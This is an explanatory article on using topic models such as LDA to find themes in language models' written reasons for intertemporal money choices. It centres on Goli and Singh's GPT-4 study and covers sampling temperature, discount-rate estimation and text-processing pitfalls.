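# Topic modelling of language model reasoning text to find hidden factors behind differing answers

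## What the method tries to find out

Researchers use topic modelling of reasoning text to look for reasons why a language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to text) gives different answers to similar questions. They have the model explain every answer, use a statistical method to find recurring themes in the explanations, and check which themes appear or disappear as the circumstances of the question change. Reasoning text is any text in which the model gives reasons for an answer, whether before or after the answer itself. The researchers hope to find hidden factors, which are considerations that nobody recorded or deliberately varied but that may account for differences in the answers.

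In *A Cross-Linguistic Analysis of Intertemporal Preferences in GPT-3.5*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave OpenAI's models a choice about money. Later versions of the preprint included GPT-4, and one question offered it either 1,000 tokens in one month or 1,562 tokens in 25 months. The tokens are play money, used so that the question doesn't name a currency tied to any language. The larger sum is what 1,000 tokens grow to in two years at 25% a year (1,000 × 1.25² ≈ 1,562). Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to think step by step, and it wrote about whether the need for the tokens was urgent and what an early payment could earn elsewhere.

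The choices shifted with the length of the wait and the language of the question. For example, when GPT-4 gave choices without reasons, it took the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% of the time in Russian. The choices alone cannot explain that gap. The explanations might, but reading all 13,860 of them at a minute each would take about 230 hours, and the reader would also have to track how often each reason came up in each language and for each wait.

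The method replaces most of that reading with four steps:

1. Elicit reasons. Ask the model the same kind of question under many conditions and have it explain each answer. A condition is one combination of the things the researcher varies, here a wait, an interest rate and a language.
2. Find topics. Fit a topic model, a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a collection of texts without a list of themes to start from. Each text then has a share for every topic, and the shares of a text sum to one.
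3. Relate topics to conditions. See which shares rise and fall with the wait, the interest rate or the language. Goli and Singh found, for example, that talk of risk took up more of the text as the wait grew.
4. Test the resulting hypothesis with people, in an experiment that varies the suspected factor on purpose.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and draws one at random according to those probabilities. That piece becomes part of the text used to compute the next probabilities, so an early draw can affect everything after it. Two runs of the same question may therefore start with different considerations and end in different choices.

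On many models the researcher can adjust how random the draw is, through a setting known as temperature. If the model gives piece *i* a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the most likely piece of text even more likely, and near zero the model picks it almost every time. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together. If the model has a 90% chance of writing "1" next and a 10% chance of writing "2", a temperature of 0.5 changes the split to roughly 99 to 1, and a temperature of 2 changes it to 75 to 25. But if the split starts at 99.9 to 0.1, a temperature of 2 only changes it to 97 to 3. Goli and Singh used a temperature of 1 to get enough variation across responses.

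Random sampling varies a model's answers less when the model is already sure of its choice. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rate people's ability on a five-point scale, based on sentences like "Mike can bake a cake" with *even* or *only* added. They ran each of 60 sentences 20 times at temperature 1, in each of four layouts of the scale. Every rating of an *only* sentence was a 5. The 108 people who did the same task averaged 4.31 and disagreed with one another. Changing the temperature between 0 and 2 made little difference on a subset of the sentences. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated surveys, where the average answer moved by at most about 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 4 across three temperatures. A one-digit rating leaves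 little room for chance, but a long explanation involves a random draw at every word, so its wording can vary from run to run even when the choice does not.

Many newer models don't let users set the temperature. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must omit the setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as survey respondents, reports the same limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who repeats Goli and Singh's procedure on such models must use the provider's default, and can only find out how random the answers are by asking the same question again.

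### Synthetic respondents and conjoint studies

A synthetic respondent is a language model that a researcher prompts to answer a survey or experiment as a person would. Usually the prompt describes the person. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 such descriptions, or personas, from real participants in the European Social Survey. Each listed 31 attributes, among them country, age, years of education, feelings about household income and 21 personal values. The model then answered questions on trust, immigration, climate and so on "from the perspective of" that person. Companies sell these answers as a quick and cheap substitute for fieldwork, and researchers use them to try out questionnaires. Goli and Singh's basic prompt had hardly any persona. It asked the model to assume it was a survey participant who gets paid in tokens, so the language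 of the question was almost the only hint of who might be answering.

Their study is also a conjoint study, a survey in which people choose between options whose attributes the researcher varies systematically. A phone maker might offer one phone at $300 with a two-day battery and another at $400 with a three-day battery, then change the figures from question to question. From many choices, it can work out how much an extra day of battery is worth to buyers without asking them directly. Goli and Singh's options had two attributes, the amount and the date of payment. One can estimate a discount rate from the choices. This is the yearly rate at which a later reward loses value to the chooser, so a higher rate means less patience.

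A conjoint study can only estimate the effects of attributes that the researcher included. Suppose two people both take the 1,000 tokens. One has rent to pay, while the other doesn't need the money but doubts that the payer will still be around in two years. The design includes neither the rent nor the doubt, so the estimate treats both choices as impatience. Goli and Singh's "chain-of-thought conjoint" addresses this gap by having the model reason step by step before it chooses, since the reasoning may show different motives behind the same choice.

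### People, conditions and chance

Answers to the same kind of question can differ because different people answer, because the conditions change, or by chance even when the people and conditions stay the same. The first two causes produce heterogeneity, meaning systematic differences that, unlike chance differences, would remain if one asked again.

For an answer $Y$ under condition $c$, the total variation splits into two parts:

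$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid c]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid c)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the answers vary between conditions, and the second measures how much they vary within a condition. In a survey of people, the variation within a condition includes both differences between people and each person's own inconsistency. When a single model gives all the answers, that variation is only sampling noise.

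It is tempting to treat a thousand runs of a model as a thousand respondents, and the figures from Suchecki and Florès show how far off that is. The 31 attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in the real participants' answers. On the same scale, they accounted for 62% in the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% in those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Most of what makes real people differ, then, lies outside the persona, and repetition did not bring it back. When Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs came to only 12% of the variation that the attributes had left unexplained in people. (Some of that human remainder is error in measuring attitudes, so 12% may understate the match a little.)

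A persona is also part of the prompt. When two synthetic respondents disagree because one was told to be a Polish retiree and the other a Spanish student, the researcher has compared two conditions rather than two people. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained 92% of the variance in models' descriptions of themselves, and differences between repeated conversations explained about 7%.

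Chance can matter much more than that in other tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variance in how much the models produced to sampling and 4% to the wording of the prompt. A researcher who takes one answer per prompt in such a task may well mistake noise for an effect. Researchers can avoid this by asking repeatedly and measuring each source of variation separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures noise with ten runs of one prompt, the effect of phrasing with 30 rewordings at temperature 0, and differences between models with the spread of their average answers.

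Goli and Singh ran GPT-4 only ten times per condition because of cost and query limits. If the true share of choices for the later option in some condition is 30%, the standard error from ten runs is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, and anything from one to five such choices would be unremarkable. A single condition therefore shows very little. But each language has 63 combinations of wait and interest rate, and the standard error over those 630 runs is below two points.

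A model's reasoning text bears directly on only one of the three sources, the conditions. The researcher set them, knows which text came from which, and can repeat any of them. Two runs under one condition may show which reasons tend to accompany which choice, but the runs have no lasting difference to explain. Differences between people affect the text only indirectly, because the model learned from text that people wrote. Goli and Singh suggest that GPT-4 raised different topics in different languages because speakers of those languages discuss such choices differently. This conjecture about people is plausible, but more output from the model cannot confirm it.

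### From survey answers to model explanations

Long before language models, survey researchers had more written explanations than they could read. Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, and defenders valued them because they don't suggest particular answers. Critics objected that the replies depend on how well someone can put a view into words. *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, 2014) reported that political scientists rarely analysed such replies, largely because of the labour. Someone had to define the categories and write examples, coders had to read every reply, and the researcher had to check whether the coders agreed. A few earlier attempts to automate this work had left out what the researcher knew about each respondent.

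Roberts and colleagues proposed the structural topic model, in which the share of a topic can depend on recorded features of each text, such as the writer's party or experimental group. In one of their examples, an experiment encouraged some Americans to worry about immigration and asked others only to think about it. Using only the replies and the recorded features, the model found a topic about crime, welfare and jobs. Its share was 0.28 higher among those encouraged to worry (90% interval 0.23 to 0.33), and 0.09 higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Two research assistants had coded the same replies by hand, and their coding also showed an effect of the encouragement.

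In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, published in *Marketing Science*, Goli and Singh (2024) applied this approach to a language model's explanations, using an older and simpler topic model. Their first preprint, from May 2023, studied the choices of GPT-3.5, and its prompt said there was no need to explain them. They added the explanations and topic modelling when they studied GPT-4.

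Later papers have also grouped model explanations by theme. *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour* (2025) grouped models' reasons for choosing a means of travel, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) grouped 1,350 explanations of answers to statistics questions, and *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) grouped 1,976 explanations of answers to psychological questionnaires. All three study the model itself, so their findings about what models write do not need an experiment on people. Goli and Singh wanted to learn about consumers, which requires the fourth step.

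GPT-4 was much less patient than people in comparable studies, and its answers changed when it had to reason first. Goli warned in the publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses* (2024), that using models "in place of human respondents could be misleading". Singh added that the models' text could still help researchers form hypotheses about what drives preferences, which they could then test with human subjects.

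The two positions are compatible, because a suggestion doesn't need to be as reliable as a measurement. Substituting GPT-4's discount rate for that of German savers produces a false finding if the rate is wrong, while testing whether the risk considerations in GPT-4's text also matter to German savers only wastes an experiment if they don't. Wasted experiments still cost money, so the method is worth using only if its suggestions are better than those a researcher could get by thinking about the problem for an afternoon or asking fifty people.

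Asking people whether they were thinking about risk would not be enough either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that psychologists have known since the 1970s that the reasons people give for their behaviour often differ from its actual causes. An experiment has to vary how certain the later payment is and test whether people's choices change.

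## Getting the model to explain its answers

Goli and Singh asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions and had each model pick an option without explaining its choice. They then had GPT-4 answer the questions again, reasoning before it chose. Comparing the two GPT-4 runs shows how much asking for reasons changes its choices. This matters because topic modelling can only use the answers that come with reasons.

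### The questions

Every question offered 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger sum later. Neither payment was immediate, because people often give special weight to money they can have today, and that is hard to separate from their general patience. The gap between the two payments was 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months. The size of the later payment followed from one of seven yearly interest rates: 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 or 200%. For a gap of $d$ months and an interest rate $i$, the later payment was

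$$r_2 = 1000\,(1+i)^{d/12}$$

At 50% a year and a gap of 18 months, this gives 1000 × 1.5^1.5, or about 1,837. The model therefore chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,837 tokens in 19 months. Across all the combinations, the later payment ran from 1,004 tokens to 27,000. (The paper's text lists only eight payment dates and leaves out month 19, but its table of rewards has all nine.)

Goli and Singh asked the questions in 22 languages. They had GPT-4 make and explain ten choices for each combination of gap and rate in every language, which produced the 13,860 texts. GPT-3.5 cost about a thirtieth as much to run, so they could afford to collect 100 choices from it for each combination, without explanations.

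Ten of the languages have weak future-time reference, meaning that their grammar doesn't normally require a marker for the future. A German can say "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go to the cinema tomorrow", where an English speaker would normally need "will" or "going to". The other twelve, including English, have strong future-time reference. The economist Keith Chen reported in 2013 that speakers of weak-reference languages save more, so Goli and Singh could check whether the models showed the same difference.

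### The conversation

A chat model accessed in this way keeps no memory between requests, so the researcher's program has to send the whole conversation every time. Goli and Singh made use of this. They began a new conversation for every question, so that no answer could affect the next one, and they wrote part of the model's side of the conversation themselves. For the explained choices, the procedure went as follows:

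1. Tell the model to assume it is a survey participant paid in tokens, to think step by step and to explain its decision.
2. Insert a reply in the model's name, agreeing to explain the decision and then choose.
3. Ask the question, listing the earlier payment first in half of the runs and second in the other half.
4. Save the model's explanation.
5. Send a second query that asks only for the choice, (1) or (2).
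6. Have another instance of GPT translate the explanation into English.

GPT had also translated the questions from English. Each translation can add or remove themes, which is another artefact of wording.

The reply was inserted because GPT sometimes answered the opening instruction by pointing out that an AI language model has no preferences. With an agreement already in the conversation, it was less likely to refuse. The choices therefore show what GPT does once it has agreed to play a participant, but not how often it would agree. The reply also puts the reasons before the choice.

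With the second query, the researcher doesn't have to search free text for the model's choice. But the reply to that query is another answer from the model. If the model weighs both options in its explanation without clearly deciding, the choice comes from the second query, and the saved text may contain nothing that explains it.

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list. Shuffling the options so that both orders are equally common cancels this bias out of the average, but the average may then mean very little. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years. The model took the later payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first.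 The order of the options decided most of the choices, but the overall figure of 55% looks like a mild preference for waiting. Studies that shuffle the options should report results for each order separately.

### How the request for reasons changed the choices

GPT-4 chose the later payment 16% of the time when it answered without giving reasons, and 34.5% of the time when it had to reason first. With reasoning, its choices also responded more strongly to the interest rate, and the ranking of the languages from least to most patient answers changed considerably.

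GPT-3.5 took the later payment 22% of the time, which makes it look more patient than GPT-4 without reasons, but its choices showed no clear response to the interest rate. For a given language and gap, an extra 1,000 tokens changed its chance of waiting by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. It could compare amounts when both payments came on the same date. It then took the larger one 74% of the time, and more often as the difference grew. Goli and Singh call such preferences lexicographic, meaning that the choice depends first on time, and on the amount only when the times are equal. GPT-3.5 still waited 2.8 percentage points less often in languages with strong future-time reference, so a model can show the expected difference between languages without trading time against money.

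Why should an explanation change the choice? When a model answers with a single symbol, its choice depends only on the scores it gives to the possible symbols. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that these choices fit a standard economic model exactly, with the scores as the values of the options and the temperature as the amount of noise. When the model has to reason first, it draws a whole text $r$ before it draws the answer $a$ to the question $q$. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the texts it might have written:

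$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose half of a model's explanations are about what the money could earn, and the model chooses the later payment after 60% of these. The other half are about urgent needs, and it chooses the later payment after 10% of these. It will then choose the later payment in 35% of runs, regardless of how often it would do so if asked for only an answer. The request for reasons is also part of $q$, so its wording alone can change the choice.

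Reasoning does not make every model more patient, and nothing in this formula implies that it should. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family 27 choices between money today and more money later, and searched for the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which each model would switch. Without reasons, the 4-billion-parameter model had a switching point in 26 of the 27 choices. With reasons, it had one in only 10, because it repeatedly wrote that money today gives "immediate access" and then chose it. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 8 switching points without reasons to 12 with them. When told to answer as a heroin patient and give reasons, the larger model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote that waiting might help its recovery. By contrast, real heroin patients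 discounted the future about twice as steeply as the comparison group.

The effect also appears in choices that don't involve time. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested what sums six models would accept for an inconvenience, and found that step-by-step reasoning consistently lowered the value the models put on the inconvenience. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles. For most of the conversational models, which have no separate reasoning phase, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought their choices closer to maximizing expected payoff. Asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of that gain.

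People's choices also change when they have to think about their reasons. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who simply rated them. Goli and Singh cite this work as a reason not to compare GPT-4's explained choices directly with studies in which people only had to choose. The topics call for the same caution, because themes in the explained choices may account for those choices, but GPT-4 chooses differently when it doesn't explain.

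### From choices to discount rates

To compare GPT-4 with people, Goli and Singh estimated a yearly discount rate $\delta$ from its choices. A reward $r$ that arrives in $m$ months has a present value of

$$V = \frac{r}{(1+\delta)^{m/12}}$$

and the probability of taking the earlier payment is

$$P(\text{sooner}) = \frac{V_{\text{sooner}}^{1/\mu}}{V_{\text{sooner}}^{1/\mu} + V_{\text{later}}^{1/\mu}}$$

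The parameter $\mu$ measures noise in the model's choices. When $\mu$ is near zero, the model always takes the option with the higher present value, and when $\mu$ is very large, it chooses almost at random. The estimates are the values of $\delta$ and $\mu$ that make the observed choices most probable.

In this design the formulas reduce to something simpler. Inserting the two payments gives the odds of waiting:

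$$\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})} = \left(\frac{1+i}{1+\delta}\right)^{d/(12\mu)}$$

The model is equally likely to wait or not when the interest rate equals the discount rate, whatever the gap. With a discount rate of 130%, it should therefore start to favour waiting once the interest rate offered exceeds 130% a year.

The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4 were:

| | Weak future-time reference | Strong future-time reference |
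|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 171.5% to 194.8% | 194.8% to 221.0% |
| Reasons, then choice | 120.6% to 136.7% | 130.1% to 147.0% |

At a discount rate of 183%, the middle of the top-left interval, a token due in a year is worth about 35% of a token today. With reasons, the corresponding figure is about 44%. The human studies that Goli and Singh use for comparison all found discount rates below 100%, often far below. When they replaced tokens with US dollars in English, GPT-4's rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in two earlier studies of people. With Danish kroner, it was 129%, compared with 25% and 28% in two Danish studies.

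The exact figures are less trustworthy than the overall finding of impatience because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Most of the estimates fall between 100% and 200%, but the design has no interest rates in that gap. It also has none above 200%, although the middle of the estimate for strong-reference languages without reasons is 208%.

The difference between the language groups also shrinks when GPT-4 has to explain its answers, from about 25 percentage points to about 10, measured from the midpoints of the intervals. If one treats the two groups as independent samples, the remaining gap is roughly 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. This is a problem for the next steps of the method, because topic modelling can only be used to find the reasons behind the language gap in the explained choices, where the gap is least certain.

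### What newer models do

These results describe two models from 2023, in versions dated March and June of that year. Newer models are far more patient.

*EconEvals* (2025) tested 16 models released between 2024 and late 2025. Each had to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and give its reasoning. The yearly discount rates that best fitted their choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9%. The 20% cap on fitted rates can't explain these low figures, because a model as impatient as GPT-4 was in 2023 would have taken the $100 nearly every time and been given a rate of 20%.

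Rios-Sialer and colleagues found similar patience in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. When the later payment was $100,000, equivalent to the $20,000 growing by about 18% a year, GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 81% of the time. Both always chose the later payment when it was $300,000.

By one measure, these newer models discount delayed rewards less than people do. A standard 27-choice questionnaire is used to estimate $k$ in the formula $V = A/(1+kD)$, where $V$ is the present value of a reward $A$ delayed by $D$ days. The comparison group of people had a $k$ of about 0.013, at which a reward loses half its value in 77 days. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured 0.0016 for a Gemini and a Claude model, at which the same loss takes 625 days. GPT-4 had discounted delayed rewards more than people do.

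Some of this change may come from the questions. Goli and Singh asked about play money for the model itself, while *EconEvals* asked about dollars for a user, and a cautious model might advise waiting more often than it would choose to wait itself. Still, GPT-4's rate was above 100% even in dollars, and the questions seem unlikely to explain a difference that large. Small changes to the question also mattered little within *EconEvals*, where six of the models answered versions that gave the user one of 36 names. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the resulting rates, and the names had no detectable effect.

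A patient model can still make unreasonable choices about time. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model, with reasoning switched on, needed less compensation to accept longer waits than shorter ones. The 8-billion-parameter version needed more for longer waits, as one would expect.

Some models' answers may not vary enough for the method to work. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later payment, and asked at which choice they would switch to the later one. They also assigned the models roles, locations and attitudes. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, became much more patient when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented. GPT-4o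 tended to shift in the opposite direction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, so a topic model would have no differences to explain. A small trial that asks only for answers would reveal this before anyone pays for thousands of texts.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A researcher can also ask for the choice first and the reasons afterwards. The model then draws the answer from the question alone and writes the reasons with the answer already in front of it:

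$$P(a, r \mid q) = P(a \mid q)\,P(r \mid q, a)$$

If the request for reasons comes only in a second message, after the model has answered, the reasons can't have influenced the answer. The model makes the same choices it would have made anyway, which avoids the sixteen-versus-thirty-four-percent problem. However, the text may only defend the answer. Models that took the early payment could mention urgent needs, and those that waited could mention investment returns, even if neither consideration played any part in the choice, because a model asked for its reasons after choosing will give ones that support its choice.

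When the model gives its reasons before its answer, those reasons can affect the answer, but the order doesn't show that any particular reason did. The model may have been heading for one option from the start and written a case for it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues even found explanations that argued for money today followed by the answer "LATER". Separate tests are needed to find out whether stated reasons produce answers.

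Asking a model for its reasons before it answers is therefore better for finding possible causes of its answers. Asking afterwards is better for describing how the model justifies its ordinary choices, and for comparisons with surveys that ask people why they answered as they did.

Studies don't always distinguish reasoning written before an answer from an explanation written after it. *EconEvals* asks the model to choose and to explain its choice, without specifying the order. Ge and colleagues list the same gap as a limitation of their study. Mazyaki and colleagues tried a third variant, telling models to think step by step but keep the steps to themselves and return only a number. A conversational model that writes only a number has no text in which to work through the steps, so the instruction is little more than a change of wording.

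The safest design is to ask the model every question in three versions: choice only, reasons before the choice, and choice first with the reasons requested later. The difference between the first two versions measures how much reasoning shifts the choice. Topics that appear in the explanations from both the second and third versions are less likely to depend on the order, though they could still come from the wording of the question.

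### Requested explanations and reasoning traces

Developers train many newer models, called reasoning models, to write a long working text, or trace, and then a separate reply for the user, without being told to reason first. Like the explanations in Goli and Singh's procedure, the trace comes before the answer, but it serves a different purpose. A requested explanation is written for a reader and tends to be short and orderly, while a trace may contain calculations, abandoned ideas and guesses about what the user wants.

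Those guesses can be useful. Tak and colleagues told models to feel emotions such as fear and found that the reasoning traces had a neutral tone. The models reasoned about how a frightened person should choose and then chose accordingly. If asked to explain its choice in the role of that person, a model might mention only the fear, and a topic model would then classify an instruction from the prompt as a motive.

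The full trace is often unavailable. Open-weight models such as Qwen3, which anyone can download and run, provide all of it, but companies with closed models often show only a summary. A topic model can't recover a consideration that the summary drops, even one that took up half of the trace, and a topic's share of the summary may differ greatly from its share of the reasoning. Researchers who only have summaries can study which themes appear in them, but they have little basis for estimating each theme's share of the reasoning.

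Asking a reasoning model for an explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation comes after the trace. Even if the prompt says "explain, then choose", the model may have settled on its choice before it starts the explanation. This would fit Ge and colleagues' finding that requests for explanations left the choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost unchanged, although two other reasoning models shifted when asked for a mathematical explanation.

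Researchers can't use a model that always reasons, such as GPT-6 Astra, for the choice-only condition either, because it reasons before answering even when told to reply with a single digit. To repeat the comparison in which GPT-4 went from 16% to 34.5%, they need a model whose reasoning they can turn off, such as the original Qwen3 models.

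## Turning explanations into topics

Goli and Singh used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard probabilistic topic model, to find the themes in GPT-4's explanations. LDA treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary. A topic about risk, for example, gives high probabilities to "risk" and "uncertainty". The researcher chooses the number of topics, and LDA infers their content from which words tend to appear in the same texts.

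### How LDA works

LDA starts from a simplified account of how a text comes about. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the model, and Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, explain a common version of it:

1. For each topic $k$, draw a probability for every word in the vocabulary: $\phi_k \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\beta)$.
2. For each text $d$, draw a share for every topic: $\theta_d \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$.
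3. For each word slot in the text, draw a topic according to the shares $\theta_d$, then draw a word according to that topic's probabilities.

Suppose a text is 60% about risk and 40% about urgent needs, and the word "wait" has a probability of 2% in the risk topic and 5% in the needs topic. The chance that any given slot holds "wait" is then 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 3.2%. In general,

$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

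People do not write the way the topic model describes, and the model ignores word order. Blei and colleagues state in a footnote that they make "no epistemological claims" about the topics beyond their use in describing the probabilities of words.

The Dirichlet distribution in the first two steps is a distribution over sets of shares that sum to one. With the same $\alpha$ for every topic, its density is

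$$p(\theta_d) \propto \prod_k \theta_{dk}^{\alpha-1}$$

$\alpha$ acts like a number of imaginary words on each topic that every text contains before its real words are counted. A value below 1 favours texts that concentrate on a few topics, while a value above 1 favours even mixtures. The other setting, $\beta$, works in the same way for the words within a topic, so a small value favours topics that use few words. These two distributions are the model's priors, meaning its assumptions before it is fitted to any data.

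The researcher observes only the words and which text each one came from. Fitting the model means inferring the topic of each word slot, the topic shares of each text and the word probabilities of each topic. In the basic version, the researcher sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the number of topics.

### Gibbs sampling

One way to work backwards is Gibbs sampling. It begins by assigning every word slot to a topic at random. It then goes through the slots one at a time, removes the current word from the counts and draws a new topic for it, with probability

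$$p(\text{topic } k) \propto (n_{dk} + \alpha)\,\frac{n_{kw} + \beta}{n_k + V\beta}$$

Here $n_{dk}$ is the number of other words in the same text currently assigned to topic $k$, $n_{kw}$ is the number of times this word is assigned to topic $k$ across all texts, $n_k$ is the number of words in topic $k$, and $V$ is the vocabulary size.

Take a small collection with two topics, A and B, a vocabulary of six words, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The word to assign is "risk". Of the other words in its text, three belong to A and one belongs to B. In the rest of the collection, "risk" fills 4 of A's 20 word slots and 1 of B's 20. The two products are

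$$A:\ (3 + 0.5)\,\frac{4 + 0.1}{20 + 0.6} \approx 0.697 \qquad B:\ (1 + 0.5)\,\frac{1 + 0.1}{20 + 0.6} \approx 0.080$$

Dividing 0.697 by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 0.90 that the word goes to A. The rest of the text alone would give A a probability of 0.70, and the word's use across the collection alone would give it 0.79. Both favour A, so the combined probability is higher than either.

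LDA also handles words with several meanings this way. Steyvers and Griffiths show it assigning the word "play" to a music, theatre or games topic, depending on the other words in the passage.

Each assignment changes the counts for the next one. Over many passes, words that keep appearing in the same texts therefore tend to end up in the same topic. The researcher discards the early passes, which still reflect the random start, and estimates the shares from later ones:

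$$\hat\theta_{dk} = \frac{n_{dk} + \alpha}{N_d + K\alpha}$$

$N_d$ is the number of words in the text and $K$ is the number of topics. If "risk" goes to topic A in the example, the text has four words in A and one in B, so A's share is 4.5/6, or 75%.

Steyvers and Griffiths tested the procedure on 16 artificial texts that mixed two known topics. The money topic gave "money", "loan" and "bank" a probability of one third each, and the river topic did the same for "river", "stream" and "bank". After 64 passes, the sampler estimated 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39 for the money topic and 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 for the river topic. LDA can therefore recover topics at least roughly when the texts were generated by the process LDA is based on.

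With short texts, the choice of $\alpha$ can matter a lot. Steyvers and Griffiths found that $\alpha = 50/K$ worked well for many collections. In one example they fitted 100 topics, so $\alpha$ was 0.5, and the texts averaged about 150 words. With four topics, the same rule gives $\alpha = 12.5$, which adds 12.5 imaginary words per topic, or 50 in total, to every text. An explanation with 40 usable words, all about risk, would then get a risk share of 52.5/90, or 58%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would get 96%. A large $\alpha$ therefore makes explanations look more alike, and differences between conditions look smaller than they are.

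### From GPT-4's explanations to three labels

After translating the explanations into English, Goli and Singh processed them as follows:

1. Split each text into words and put them in lower case.
2. Remove numbers, words of fewer than three characters, common words such as "the" (known as stopwords), and further stopwords specific to this task.
3. Reduce the remaining words to their stems, so that "invest", "investing" and "investment" all become "invest".
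4. Count how often each stem occurs in each text, ignoring the order. This is the "bag of words".
5. Fit LDA with four topics and name them after looking at the 20 most probable stems in each.

These steps can erase the difference between opposite arguments. For example, "I don't need the money immediately, so waiting 24 months is worth the risk" and "I need the money immediately, so waiting 24 months isn't worth the risk" both turn into the same eight stems: "immedi", "money", "month", "n't", "need", "risk", "wait" and "worth". LDA therefore can't distinguish them. A high share for the urgent needs topic means that GPT-4 wrote a lot about urgent needs, possibly to say that there weren't any. The stem "n't" is among the top 20 for that topic.

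The four lists of top stems overlap heavily. They have 80 entries but only 46 different stems, and six stems appear in all four lists: "choos", "consid", "month", "option", "receiv" and "time". Most of these simply restate the question. The stems that appear in only one list are more informative:

| Topic | Stems in no other topic's top 20 | Goli and Singh's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | also, chang, chip, decreas, risk, uncertainti | Risk and uncertainty |
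| 2 | addit, although, earlier, get, offer, reason, therefor, two | Investment and opportunity cost (merged with topic 4) |
| 3 | depend, financi, howev, increas, make, n't, need, urgent | Urgent and immediate needs |
| 4 | amount, due, earn, money, opportun, potenti, worth | Investment and opportunity cost (merged with topic 2) |

The labels for topics 1, 3 and 4 are easy to understand, but topic 2 is less clear. It shares "invest" and "use" with topic 4, but its other stems look more like words for comparing any two options. Goli and Singh merged topics 2 and 4, so a text with shares of 30% and 20% gets 50% for investment and opportunity cost. If topic 2 is mostly general comparison, the combined share overstates how much GPT-4 wrote about investing, and a change in GPT-4's phrasing could look like a change in its reasons.

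The stem "chip" is also odd, since the questions given to GPT-4 were all about tokens. "Token" appears in none of the lists, so it was probably one of the task-specific stopwords, and "chip" is probably another translation of the same word that the stopword list missed. If so, the risk topic partly depends on which languages' translations produced "chips", which is awkward for a study that compares languages. Reading the texts that contain "chip" would quickly settle this.

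### Choices that change the topics

The stopword list is one of several choices that can change the result. Removing "option" and "receive" would leave the topics with more distinctive words, but a researcher who keeps extending the list until the topics look sensible is partly choosing the result. It is better to decide on the list using a small sample of texts and not change it afterwards. Removing numbers also discards information. If GPT-4 decides by calculating the yearly return on waiting, the figures are lost, and the calculation can be detected only from words such as "interest".

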